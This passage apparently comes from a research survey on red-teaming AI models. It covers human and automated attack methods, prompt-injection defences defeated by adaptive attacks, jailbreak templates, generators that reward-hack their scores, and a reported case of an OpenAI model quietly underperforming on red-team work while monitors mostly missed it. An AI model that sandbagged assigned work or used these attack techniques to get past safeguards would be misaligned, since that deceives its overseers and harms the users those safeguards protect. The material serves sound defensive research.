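Employees can test a product before outsiders see it, and they may have some say over its release. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and models, uses its in-house testers' findings when deciding whether to release a model, and postpones the release if the model falls short.

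Microsoft's team has described its work in more detail than most, and in January 2025 Bullwinkel and colleagues published eight lessons from it. They advise testers to start from what a system can do and where people will use it, and note that testers can break an AI system without mathematical analysis of the model's internals. Automation helps a team cover more risks, but they still consider people crucial to the work. They also found that language models worsen existing security risks and add new ones, and that harms such as bias are common but hard to measure. Their last lesson is that nobody will ever solve AI safety and security, so a product needs testers for as long as people use it.

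In-house testers also pick up the habits of the people around them. One tester interviewed for *Organization Matters* said that colleagues who knew how the developers had trained a model tended to look for similar flaws and became less inventive. A manager told another tester's team to avoid any technique already described online, assuming the engineers had fixed it. That seems a bad instruction, since the team could have quickly checked whether they had.

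In July 2026 Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). Its reason, given in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, is that many of the most dangerous failures take specialist, multilingual or regional knowledge to find, and no single internal team has all of it. As part of the alliance, Microsoft has given money to 18 university laboratories on six continents and is building a network of specialists who will join its red-team operations in areas where its own staff lack expertise.

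The gifts are unrestricted, which protects the researchers' independence but means that the money may never lead to a test of a Microsoft product. One recipient studies the longer-term effects of deploying very capable AI systems (NYU, 2026), and another, a laboratory at the University of Washington, works on "sociotechnical safety" (Pistorius, 2026, *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*). In the specialist network, Microsoft will presumably choose both the testers and the targets. Longpre and colleagues complain that company programmes for selected researchers are not independent of the company's interests. Their complaint therefore applies more to the network than to the gifts. The alliance is too new to have published results.

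Older evidence suggests that experts look for different problems than a crowd does. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic compare their own data with an earlier exercise on the image generator DALL·E 2, for which the organisers picked testers by field of expertise. Those experts raised copyright and trademark problems, which the Anthropic team neither found nor considered. The comparison is loose because one exercise concerned images and the other text.

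### Anthropic's paid crowd, 2022

Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers in the United States, people paid to do short online tasks. The attacks predate ChatGPT and targeted models that are now outdated. Each worker chatted with an assistant, usually for one to four turns, and tried to make it say something harmful. The worker chose the more harmful of two replies at every turn, then rated the attack's success from 0 to 4 at the end.

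The workers did not know which model they were attacking. The researchers had built assistants with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts) and compared four versions at each size. The plain version had one sample conversation to show it how an assistant talks, and the prompted version had 14 that were helpful, honest and harmless. For the other two versions, the researchers trained a separate scoring model on the workers' choices between replies to estimate how harmless a reply was. In *rejection sampling*, the software generated 16 replies and showed the worker only the two with the best scores. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the researchers trained the assistant itself further so that its replies would score well.

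Ganguli and colleagues concluded that larger RLHF assistants were harder to attack, while size made no clear difference to the other versions. Rejection sampling gave strong protection at every size, apparently in part because the assistants that used it dodged questions. Assistants prompted with sample conversations did no better than the plain ones. This contradicted the company's earlier tests with fixed prompts, in which the sample conversations had made models noticeably less toxic. The researchers suggest that the fixed prompts were less hostile than what a person writes in a live conversation.

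The finding about RLHF is weaker than it appears because the trend with model size showed up in the scoring model's results but not in the workers' own ratings. RLHF had trained the assistants to score well with that same model, and the researchers say they expected good scores by design. Since the attackers did not notice the improvement, it needs confirmation from an evaluator that was not used in the training.

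Human judges also had trouble agreeing on whether an attack had succeeded. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 transcripts and rated the attack's success. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. With the attacker's own rating included, kappa was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's rating. The workers reported success in about 35% of their attacks, but other people reading the same conversations could easily have arrived at a different figure.

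The crowd was also less varied than its size suggests. Roughly 50 people produced about 80% of the attacks. Most workers earned a fixed sum for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some reused one template with a word or two changed. Nobody attacked the models' ability to write code. In their own informal attacks, the researchers found that the RLHF assistant would produce offensive text if they asked it to play a malevolent character, a type of attack missing from the crowd's data.

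### Two contests at DEF CON

The August 2023 contest was the first public event of its kind, Mislove (2023) wrote for the White House in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*. Participants chose from 21 challenges on a board like a television quiz show's. KQED reported that false claims about a historical political figure earned 20 points and bias against a group of people earned 50. Austin Carson, one of the organisers, wanted people of many backgrounds to take part because they phrase things and reason differently.

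The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, record 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations over two and a half days. Participants submitted a conversation for grading when they thought they had completed a challenge, and graders accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions, or about 42% (the slides give 45.39%, which doesn't match those totals). The most popular challenge, with 2,350 conversations, was to extract a hidden credit card number. Only 414 conversations tried to find harmful behaviour that appeared in another language but not in English. According to ITPro Today's summary of the organisers' later report, the chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules but easy to lead into inaccuracies.

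The 2024 contest targeted only OLMo, a language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, paired with a separate filter called WildGuard. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers wrote deliberately over-ambitious documentation for the model and invited people to prove it wrong. The 495 participants filed 200 reports and earned $7,400 in bounties. A panel judged whether each flaw was important, supported by the evidence, and inconsistent with the documentation.

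The organisers asked for "flaws" because the word *vulnerability* implies an attacker. McGregor and colleagues cite a case of harm without an attacker, in which lawyers filed court documents containing cases that a language model had invented.

Most participants started with single prompts that had worked once, and the DEF CON panel sent most reports back. The panel wanted evidence of a pattern, because any model with some randomness will occasionally go wrong. NVIDIA, by contrast, accepts one failure as proof that a failure is possible. Both standards make sense for different purposes, but a developer deciding what to repair first needs evidence of a pattern.

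During the event, the panel introduced $50 bounties for interesting single prompts and kept $500 for systematic flaws. It then found that people could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, and by the end of the first day it had stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer, frustrated at first, went on to collect $2,350 after learning to document wider failures. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early payments.

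While judging the reports, the organisers also found a mistake of their own. When WildGuard detected a harmful prompt, the software asked OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of returning a fixed refusal. This made jailbreaks easier, and participants could not see it. McGregor and colleagues concluded that developers should document the behaviour of the whole system as well as the model. They also recommended a way for participants to label outputs by hand, and a public record of accepted reports to show newcomers what good evidence looks like. CSET (2024) considered the new emphasis on evidence a step forward, though judges still spent a whole weekend reading reports by hand.

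### A month of attacks on agents

The testing company Gray Swan ran a much longer contest with AISI's support from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. They attacked agents built on 22 models from eight developers, without knowing which model they faced. The agents' tools were simulated, so no attack could move real money or expose a real patient's records.

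The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with a goal for the attacker and criteria for success. An agent might leak private data, adopt a goal that conflicted with its instructions, produce prohibited content or take a forbidden action. Automated judges gave a quick verdict, and participants could appeal to human experts.

About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. Zou and colleagues mainly report success per session, which is higher because a session can contain many attempts. Participants succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when they attacked through the chat and in 27.1% when they hid instructions in material that the agent read. For forbidden actions, the two rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. Claude models resisted attacks best, but participants made every model fail on every type of behaviour in the contest.

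Zou and colleagues then tried successful attacks on models other than their original targets. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses. One reusable template, in which attackers only had to insert a new harmful task, worked for 58% of behaviours on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Larger or more capable models were not consistently safer. The template's success rates don't predict how well a typical attack would work today, because they describe models from early 2025 and the template was among the most widely effective submitted.

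### Costs and coverage

Published costs cover different things, and none of them includes the full price of an exercise.

| | Who takes part | Known costs | What they are good at finding | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Employees | Salaries | Flaws in the whole product before release | Problems outside the staff's languages and fields, or outside the developers' assumptions |
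| Invited experts | Specialists in a subject, language or region | $25,000 for each of two laboratories in Microsoft's alliance, according to NYU and Pistorius | Harms that take specialist knowledge to recognise | Anything outside the fields the host thought to invite |
| Paid crowd | Temporary workers | At least $60,000 in pay for Ganguli and colleagues, or about $1.50 an attack; engineering and computing cost at least several times more | Common failures, in numbers large enough to train safeguards | Technical harms and slow, elaborate attacks |
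| Open contest | Anyone who enters | $171,800 in prizes for Zou and colleagues, or under $3 a success | Unexpected techniques, and weaknesses that several models share | Challenges that participants find dull or unrewarding |

A low price per attack can be misleading, since a thousand variations on one template may reveal only one flaw. Judging the results also costs money. McGregor and colleagues compare each of their 200 reports to a small scientific paper that needs peer review.

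### Findings that nobody wants

A tester's discovery helps users only if somebody acts on it. For *Organization Matters*, Bixuan Ren, EunJeong Cheon and Jianghui Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with people who did. Eleven described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. Acting on a serious finding that late requires expensive changes and delays the launch.

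On the fifth day of an exercise, one interviewee's boss hinted that the testers should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another interviewee's team found that it could fabricate disaster warnings and interrupt the sensors behind an AI weather service. Managers first thought the fabricated warnings might make good promotional material. When they understood that the flaw was in the system's basic design and the defenders couldn't fix it, they angrily ordered the testers to stop.

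Elsewhere, testing was too narrow to be likely to turn up awkward findings. One tester checked whether a chatbot would repeat any of the 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive keywords on a government list. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the "second least" compliant in its industry, since regulators would go after the worst offender. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, warn that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", and the engineer came close to admitting that the retailer engaged in it.

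The testers often had little power to object. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Ren, Cheon and Li recommend testing throughout development, when changes are cheaper, and studying real users to decide which harms matter. Their sample is small and limited to China, and they found some interviewees through other interviewees, so the study can't show how common such pressure is. But developers in other countries also have an incentive to ignore problems that are found late and are expensive to fix.

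### The effect on testers

Testers may spend their days reading about abuse or looking at violent images, much as content moderators do. They also have to imagine what a cruel or dangerous person would ask for. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) calls this an "antagonistic imagination" and notes that little research exists on its psychological effects. Studies of people in comparable jobs show that long exposure to disturbing material can lead to lasting symptoms and substance abuse.

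To protect its workers in 2022, Anthropic warned them about the content, let them choose their own topics and encouraged breaks. Reviewers, who read other people's attacks, could preview a transcript and skip it. They earned at least $20 an hour with no quota and shared a chat channel with the researchers. In 49 survey responses from 15 reviewers, the average rating for feeling upset was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. That is encouraging, but the survey was voluntary, and anyone who found the work distressing could have left without answering.

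Most of the companies that employed the interviewees for *Organization Matters* offered no formal psychological support, and one tester said that staff had to take responsibility for their own mental health. Images and video were especially hard to bear. One woman said her managers had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women after men complained or left, because the managers thought women were less likely to quit.

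*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) proposes borrowing *de-roling* from other professions in which people interact in a role. After a session, testers would follow a deliberate routine to leave the hostile character behind. The paper also recommends more secure employment and reminding testers that their work protects people. Job security may matter most of the three, because temporary workers who fear losing their contracts are unlikely to refuse disturbing tasks, even if they have the right to.

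### The case for public participation

Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, want the public to have a larger part in red-teaming. Their report, for the research institute Data & Society and the nonprofit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, draws on interviews with 26 people and observation of three public events. They ask whether developers treat the public as something to protect or as a resource to use. At public events, people may look for faults in a finished system but have no say in whether or how a company builds it. Singh and colleagues would base red-teaming on people's everyday experience of harm and bring that experience in early in development. They also value public events because participants learn how these systems fail.

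The 2023 contest tested broadly but not deeply, largely because of its format rather than because it was open to the public. The average conversation had 9.4 messages, counting the model's replies, so a typical participant sent about five messages before moving on. That left little room for a slow attack or for patient study of one system. Gray Swan's contest was also open to the public, but it lasted a month and drew an average of about 900 attempts per participant. At DEF CON in 2024, participants had two days but only one model to study, and some learned to build a careful case.

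Longer contests still wouldn't give the public employees' internal access or experts' training. They also wouldn't give the public influence, which is the main demand of Singh and colleagues. A patient who spends a month attacking a medical chatbot may find many dangerous answers, but by then the company has already decided what the chatbot is for.

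## Automated search for failures

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had one language model write half a million test questions for another, almost 30 times the number of conversations at the 2023 DEF CON contest. Testing at that scale makes it practical to look for rare failures, but people still have to decide what the software should look for and check what it finds.

Most automated red-teaming runs as a loop. A program called the generator writes an input, the target responds, a judge scores the response, and the generator uses the score to write the next input. To test the online shop's assistant, a generator could write a false claim about a broken kettle, and the judge could check the payment system's records for a refund. If the assistant asked for a photo instead of refusing, the judge might give partial credit, and the generator would revise the claim. The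 loop usually stops when an attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

Any part of the loop can go wrong. The generator may propose the same attack over and over, or the judge may give high scores to harmless answers. The people running the search may also set a goal so narrow that the judge doesn't count worse failures.

### One model writes questions for another

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) tested a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. Gopher was also the generator and wrote questions to open a conversation. The judge was a smaller version of Gopher that the researchers had trained to recognise offensive replies.

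The researchers compared four ways of producing questions. In the simplest, they asked the generator to continue a list of questions to ask someone, without telling it to attack anything. It wrote 500,000 questions, and the judge marked 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. In the second, they put five of these questions into the prompt as examples, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies. This raised the share of offensive replies and kept the questions about as varied. In the third, they trained the generator further on the questions that had worked. This was about as effective as giving examples, but the questions were less varied.

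The fourth method was reinforcement learning, in which the generator is rewarded according to the judge's score for each question and becomes more likely to write questions that earn high rewards. In the most aggressive setting, the generator's questions drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time. But 78% of them contained the word "invisible", because asking what someone would do if they were invisible had worked well. A developer who read only the success rate would think that the chatbot had many more flaws than the search had found.

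Reinforcement learning with a stronger penalty for departing from the generator's earlier style of writing produced questions about as difficult and varied as those of paid human attackers. About 36% of the human attackers' questions were offensive, compared with at most 19% for reinforcement learning and 2.3% for the simplest method. The simplest method is therefore useful for finding failures that a polite user might run into, while the human attackers were better at showing how the chatbot responds to provocation.

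Perez and colleagues then searched for other kinds of failure. They found that the chatbot gave out real phone numbers, including a hospital's, as its own contact details, repeated private text from its training data, and discussed some groups of people more offensively than others. A judge that checked only for offensive language would have passed a polite reply containing a hospital's phone number. Once somebody had thought of a new harm, writing a prompt to test for it usually took only a few minutes.

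### Rewarding novelty

Rewarding a generator only for success does not encourage it to search for a second flaw. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) explain that training reinforces the first few prompts that work until the generator produces little else. A successful prompt receives the same reward on its hundredth use as on its first, while an untested idea will probably fail and receive none. Making the generator's word choices more random helped less than they had hoped, since a generator can vary its wording without trying new ideas.

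Their solution is to pay for originality as well. In simplified form, the reward is

reward = R(y) + λ · B(x)

where x is the prompt, y is the target's reply, R(y) is the judge's score for how harmful the reply is, and B(x) measures how much the prompt differs from earlier ones. The weight λ sets how much novelty counts. Hong and colleagues measure novelty by comparing both the wording and the meaning of prompts, and the full reward has further terms that keep the prompts readable and the generator's choices varied.

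Suppose λ, the weight on novelty, is 0.5. A familiar prompt with a success score of 0.9 and no novelty gets a reward of 0.9. A new one with a success score of 0.7 and a novelty of 0.8 gets 1.1, so training favours the new prompt even though it works less well. As the generator repeats it, its novelty falls and the advantage disappears. If λ were 2, however, a completely novel prompt with a success score of 0 would get a reward of 2, and the generator would learn to write novel but useless prompts. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the weight therefore needs tuning. *DiveR-CT* (2024), a paper on a related method, adds that rewards based on past prompts encourage variety at first but lose their effect as training continues.

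Hong and colleagues tried their generator, a small model with 137 million parameters, on a safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 2. Meta had reported no toxic replies from it on a fixed set of prompts. The generator found 196 prompts whose replies the judge classified as toxic, but some of the published examples look misclassified. In one, the target politely told a user that a language model cannot become a doctor, and the judge put the probability of toxicity at 94%. The reply seems to mistake the user for a language model, but it is hardly toxic. The experiment found failures that the fixed prompts had missed, though probably fewer than 196.

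*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which OpenAI's researchers divided the problem in two. A language model first lists many different goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for the judge. A second model then learns to write attacks for whichever goal it receives. It makes several attempts in a row and receives a higher reward for an attempt that differs in style from the previous ones. The researchers remove the part of each attack's numerical representation that reflects its goal, so that a change of topic doesn't count as a new style.

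They multiply the parts of the reward instead of adding them, so an attack that fails completely gets no reward, however original it is. This avoids the problem with a large λ. They also penalise long attacks, because the generator could otherwise make its attacks seem original by adding irrelevant text.

Beutel and colleagues tested several methods on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, and used a general content filter to determine whether the attacks succeeded. The scores below are averages, and a higher variety score means the attacks differed more from one another.

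| Method | Success rate | Overall variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the generator with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarded only for success | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Reinforcement learning with Hong and colleagues' novelty reward | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| OpenAI's full method | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method succeeded somewhat less often but produced much more varied attacks, although the results for the novelty reward changed so much between training runs that its 69% means little. The generator also tended not to follow its assigned goals. OpenAI's multi-step attacks succeeded only about 3% of the time when judged by the specific yes-or-no questions. The generator had mostly learned to get something past the general filter's threshold, whatever the goal was. In a separate experiment on indirect prompt injection, where the specific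 questions were the only measure of success, the full method succeeded 35% of the time and prompting alone 2%.

A generator can find a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, saw this when they trained a generator to make a model output a particular phrase. The generator learned to repeat the phrase many times in the input it wrote, which raised its score because language models tend to echo repeated text. That revealed almost nothing about the defence under test. Nasr and colleagues checked all their reported attacks by hand to make sure none had exploited the scoring.

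### Searching with gradients or with answers alone

Testers with white-box access can use the model's internal calculations to guide the search. They choose a compliant opening y, a few words with which the model would begin to cooperate, and look for the input x that makes that opening most likely:

max over x of p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model continues x with y. A gradient describes how a small change to the input would affect that probability, so the search can estimate which changes will help before trying them. The objective is easy to calculate, unlike the harmfulness of a whole answer. A model that has begun to comply often continues because each word depends on the words before it. But the model can begin with an agreeable phrase and then refuse or write nonsense, so a high probability for y does not prove that the attack works.

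Gradients work best with quantities that change smoothly, such as pixel brightness, but words are discrete. That is one reason Nasr et al. consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable. The attacks also take a lot of computation. By their figures, GCG, the best-known method, queries the model about 256,000 times to find one short addition to a prompt. The resulting text is often gibberish that no ordinary user would type, which is why Perez et al. and Beutel et al. preferred readable attacks.

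Testers with black-box access can automate the search by using an attacker model that receives only the target's answers. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes two such methods, PAIR and TAP, as using an attacker model to revise prompts in ordinary language. The attacker model can respond to the target's stated reason for refusing, much as a person would, but it has less information than a gradient provides. If it received only a success or failure result for each attempt, a long run of failures would give it no information about how to improve. Nasr and colleagues therefore had another model rate each failed attempt from 1 to 10 and explain how close it had come to succeeding.

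Gradient search may have more room for improvement than its results so far suggest. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote and tested new white-box search methods without human help. Against a safety model with 20 billion parameters, these methods succeeded on up to 80% of unseen dangerous requests, compared with at most 50% for existing methods. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) cites other work showing that such methods are less effective on larger and newer models. Both findings could be true, since the most capable models are much larger than the one in *Claudini*.

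### Twelve defences and attackers who adapt

Developers of a defence usually test it on a fixed collection of known attacks, some of which they may have used to develop it. Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations argue that this is a poor test of a defence's strength, since a real attacker will study the defence and change tactics. They tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported with attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

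The team tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks for a user while an attacker hides instructions in the material the agent reads. Seven could be added to any model, and the figures below show how often attacks on them succeeded.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini |
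|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Filters suspicious text | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | Filters suspicious text | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | Filters suspicious text | 28% | 90% | 56% |
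| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The eighth, MetaSecAlign, is a model trained to ignore injected instructions. Its developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the adaptive search reached 96%. Nasr and colleagues used different tests for the other four defences. Attacks succeeded in every case tried against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, and StruQ, which trains a model to separate instructions from data. Attacks on RPO, a protective instruction added to the prompt, succeeded up to 98% of the time. Data Sentinel is a detector that checks whether a suspicious text distracts a model from a secret task. Its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but Nasr and colleagues got past it and made the model perform the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy.

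A fixed test can be misleading, as the results for GPT-5 Mini show. The fixed attack never succeeded against that model, with or without a defence, so it could not show whether any of the defences helped. Spotlighting and PIGuard did help against the adaptive search, reducing its success from 75% to less than half, though neither would stop a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would beat GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this. PIGuard also reduced the share of the benchmark's tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

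The automated attackers had information that a real attacker might lack. The search had access to each filter's confidence that the text was malicious, and the attackers that used reinforcement learning received the section of each paper that explained the defence. Nasr and colleagues justify this on the grounds that security engineers normally assume attackers know how a system works. That assumption is sensible for a published defence, but an attacker who could not see the filter's confidence would presumably need more attempts.

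The human contest partly answers the objection, because its participants did not know which defences they faced. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But this compares one run of the software with everyone who tried. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the software beat the other two. In 2025 the search was therefore roughly as good as a strong individual, and the crowd's advantage came largely from many people trying different ideas.

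### Replications in 2026

Later experiments also show that fixed tests understate the risk, but by much less than Nasr and colleagues found. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average against Qwen3-4B, a small model, and the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. On a version of Llama 3.1, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. A weaker attacker could explain these smaller gaps as easily as a stronger defence.

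A defence may hold if it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine defence configurations, in which the attacker tried to extract secrets from the model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked each reply before delivering it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This method suited the task because developers who know the secret can write code to look for it, but they could not write a comparable check for bad medical advice.

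Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, which checks every action an agent attempts against a set of rules outside the model. Progent reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. The result is encouraging, but Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that it is limited because they used one weak model and one handwritten attack template. The adaptive attack may also have done no better than the fixed ones because it was a poor attack. Nasr and colleagues had left out a related group of defences, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads untrusted text, because their attacks could not have succeeded in most of their chosen scenarios. Their results therefore don't show that every kind of defence fails.

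Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most direct follow-up in November 2026. They report that fewer than 1% of attacks taken from a public contest run by Gray Swan succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, and suggest that human red-teaming may be reaching its limits on these models. The figure is weak evidence for that because the newer models were tested on a fixed list of attacks that people had written for earlier targets. Nasr and colleagues criticised this kind of test.

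To see whether the newer models were really secure, Kurakin and colleagues had a group of AI agents work on each attack. The agents formed teams, tried different strategies, shared notes and looked at each other's best results. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents tried to make the target model take an action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording a health measurement while booking a tutoring session. The action was usually harmless, so a model couldn't pass the test merely by recognising danger. The researchers argue that someone could combine several harmless-looking actions into a damaging one.

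Even the most robust models the researchers tested fell for some attacks from the strongest attackers, and every target resisted fewer attacks as the attackers became more capable. The researchers had switched off the protections outside the Gemini models, so the results do not describe Google's finished products. They do show that a success rate means little unless readers know how capable the attacker was. The number of attempts matters too. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, in which an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

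Outsiders struggle to check such results. Kurakin and colleagues point out that most teams keep their attack software private for fear of misuse, so nobody else can run it on the next model. The only openly available adaptive attacker that Kurakin and colleagues could reproduce had very little success, even on older models.

### What PyRIT and garak leave to people

Teams that don't want to build a loop from scratch can use free software. *garak* (2024) presents the tool of that name as a counterpart to Nmap, a program that security testers use to find the machines and services on a network. In garak, probes send prompts to the target, and detectors examine the replies. Buffs alter the prompts before they reach the target, and a harness decides which probes to run and passes the replies to the detectors. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) recommends garak to companies that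 have built an internal chatbot on a downloadable model and want to test whether a jailbreak works on the chatbot.

Running garak's ready-made probes is closer to a vulnerability scan than to a red-team exercise, so a clean result is weak evidence that a product has no flaws specific to it. For example, none of the standard probes would take into account that the online shop refunds up to £50 without an employee's approval.

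Microsoft's Python Risk Identification Toolkit (PyRIT) gives testers more freedom to build their own attacks. They can connect it to different models and products and use it to send prompts in bulk, run multi-turn attacks and score the replies. *PyRIT* (2024) reports that Microsoft's red team had used it in more than 100 operations, including tests of the company's Copilot assistants. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the team used PyRIT to move from entirely manual testing to manual testing with automated support.

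Testers still choose the target, the attacker to imitate and the harms to look for. They also have to read enough replies to check the automatic scores, decide how serious each failure is, and persuade somebody to fix it. *AJAR* (2026), which introduces a competing tool, argues that PyRIT and similar frameworks mostly fix the order of an attack's steps in code. An attack may be unable to return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else unless a programmer has provided for it. Newer systems automate some of this work too. In *AutoRISE*, an AI coding agent rewrites the attack program, adding new stages or changing how it responds to a particular target.

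When testers give more of the work to AI models, the attacker model may refuse or hold back. Beutel and colleagues used a generator without safety training because one with it might have refused to write attacks. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that an OpenAI model underperformed on assigned red-teaming work and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. An automated search may therefore find nothing because the attacker held back rather than because the target is secure.

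## What a red-team result measures and what it proves

Red teams often summarize their findings as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts or attack goals that a judge counts as successful. Developers use this rate to argue that one model is safer than another or that a repair has worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the evidence often doesn't support these conclusions, because different attack success rates can measure different things.

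### The choices behind a percentage

In the simplest case, testers send each of n harmful requests once and a judge marks every reply:

attack success rate = [J(R₁; P₁) + J(R₂; P₂) + … + J(Rₙ; Pₙ)] / n

P is a request, R is the model's reply, and J is 1 if the judge counts the reply as a success for the attacker and 0 if not. If testers make 200 different false claims to the online shop's assistant and the judge finds that ten of them led to forbidden refunds, the attack success rate is 5%.

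That 5% depends first on which goals the testers chose. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks. Models had complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which the providers' rules don't forbid under any reasonable reading. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. Answering a harmless prompt raises the rate even though the model hasn't failed.

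A red-team success rate also depends on the attacks, model settings and unit of counting that the testers choose. In Gray Swan's (2025) agent contest, 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but 100% of the models failed at least once, as The Decoder reported in *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. In another contest, Gray Swan accepted an attack only if it worked in all of several test cases, and about 7% of submissions passed. More would have passed if one success had been enough.

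### How repeated attempts raise the rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p at 1%, 15 attempts give 1 − 0.99^15, or about 14%, and 392 attempts give about 98%.

The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise. Its researchers jailbroke a Llama 2 model by changing only the settings that control how it picks words. They reported success on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for GCG, a gradient search. But for each request they collected 392 replies, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while GCG's final attack got a single reply. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival with a new drug to three-year survival with the old one.

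When they repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models, the success rate with one reply per request stayed near 20% under almost all settings. With 49 replies per request, it rose as they increased the *temperature*, which makes the choice of words more random. They then sent the 160 prompts mentioned above to the smaller model 50 times each at a high temperature, with no jailbreak. The model complied at least once with 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier comparison had scored 88% on that model with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Anyone who claims to have a better jailbreak should at least show that it succeeds more often than repeating the plain request.

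The formula is a poor guide to real attacks because attempts are seldom independent. Suppose attacks on a model succeed 1% of the time on average across 100 goals. If every attempt has a 1% chance of success, 15 attempts at each goal will achieve about 14 of the goals. But if attempts at one goal always succeed and attempts at the other 99 always fail, 15 attempts at each will achieve only one.

Anthropic reports that a single adaptive attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. If every attempt had independently had that chance, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in 38% of cases within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred. The actual rates were 33.6% and 63%. Some test cases were presumably much harder than others, so extra attempts at the hard ones achieved little.

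Other kinds of dependence between attempts raise the success rate. An attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first, unless the operator blocks the account before then. Testers should therefore measure success after one, ten and a hundred attempts rather than calculate the later figures from the first.

### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

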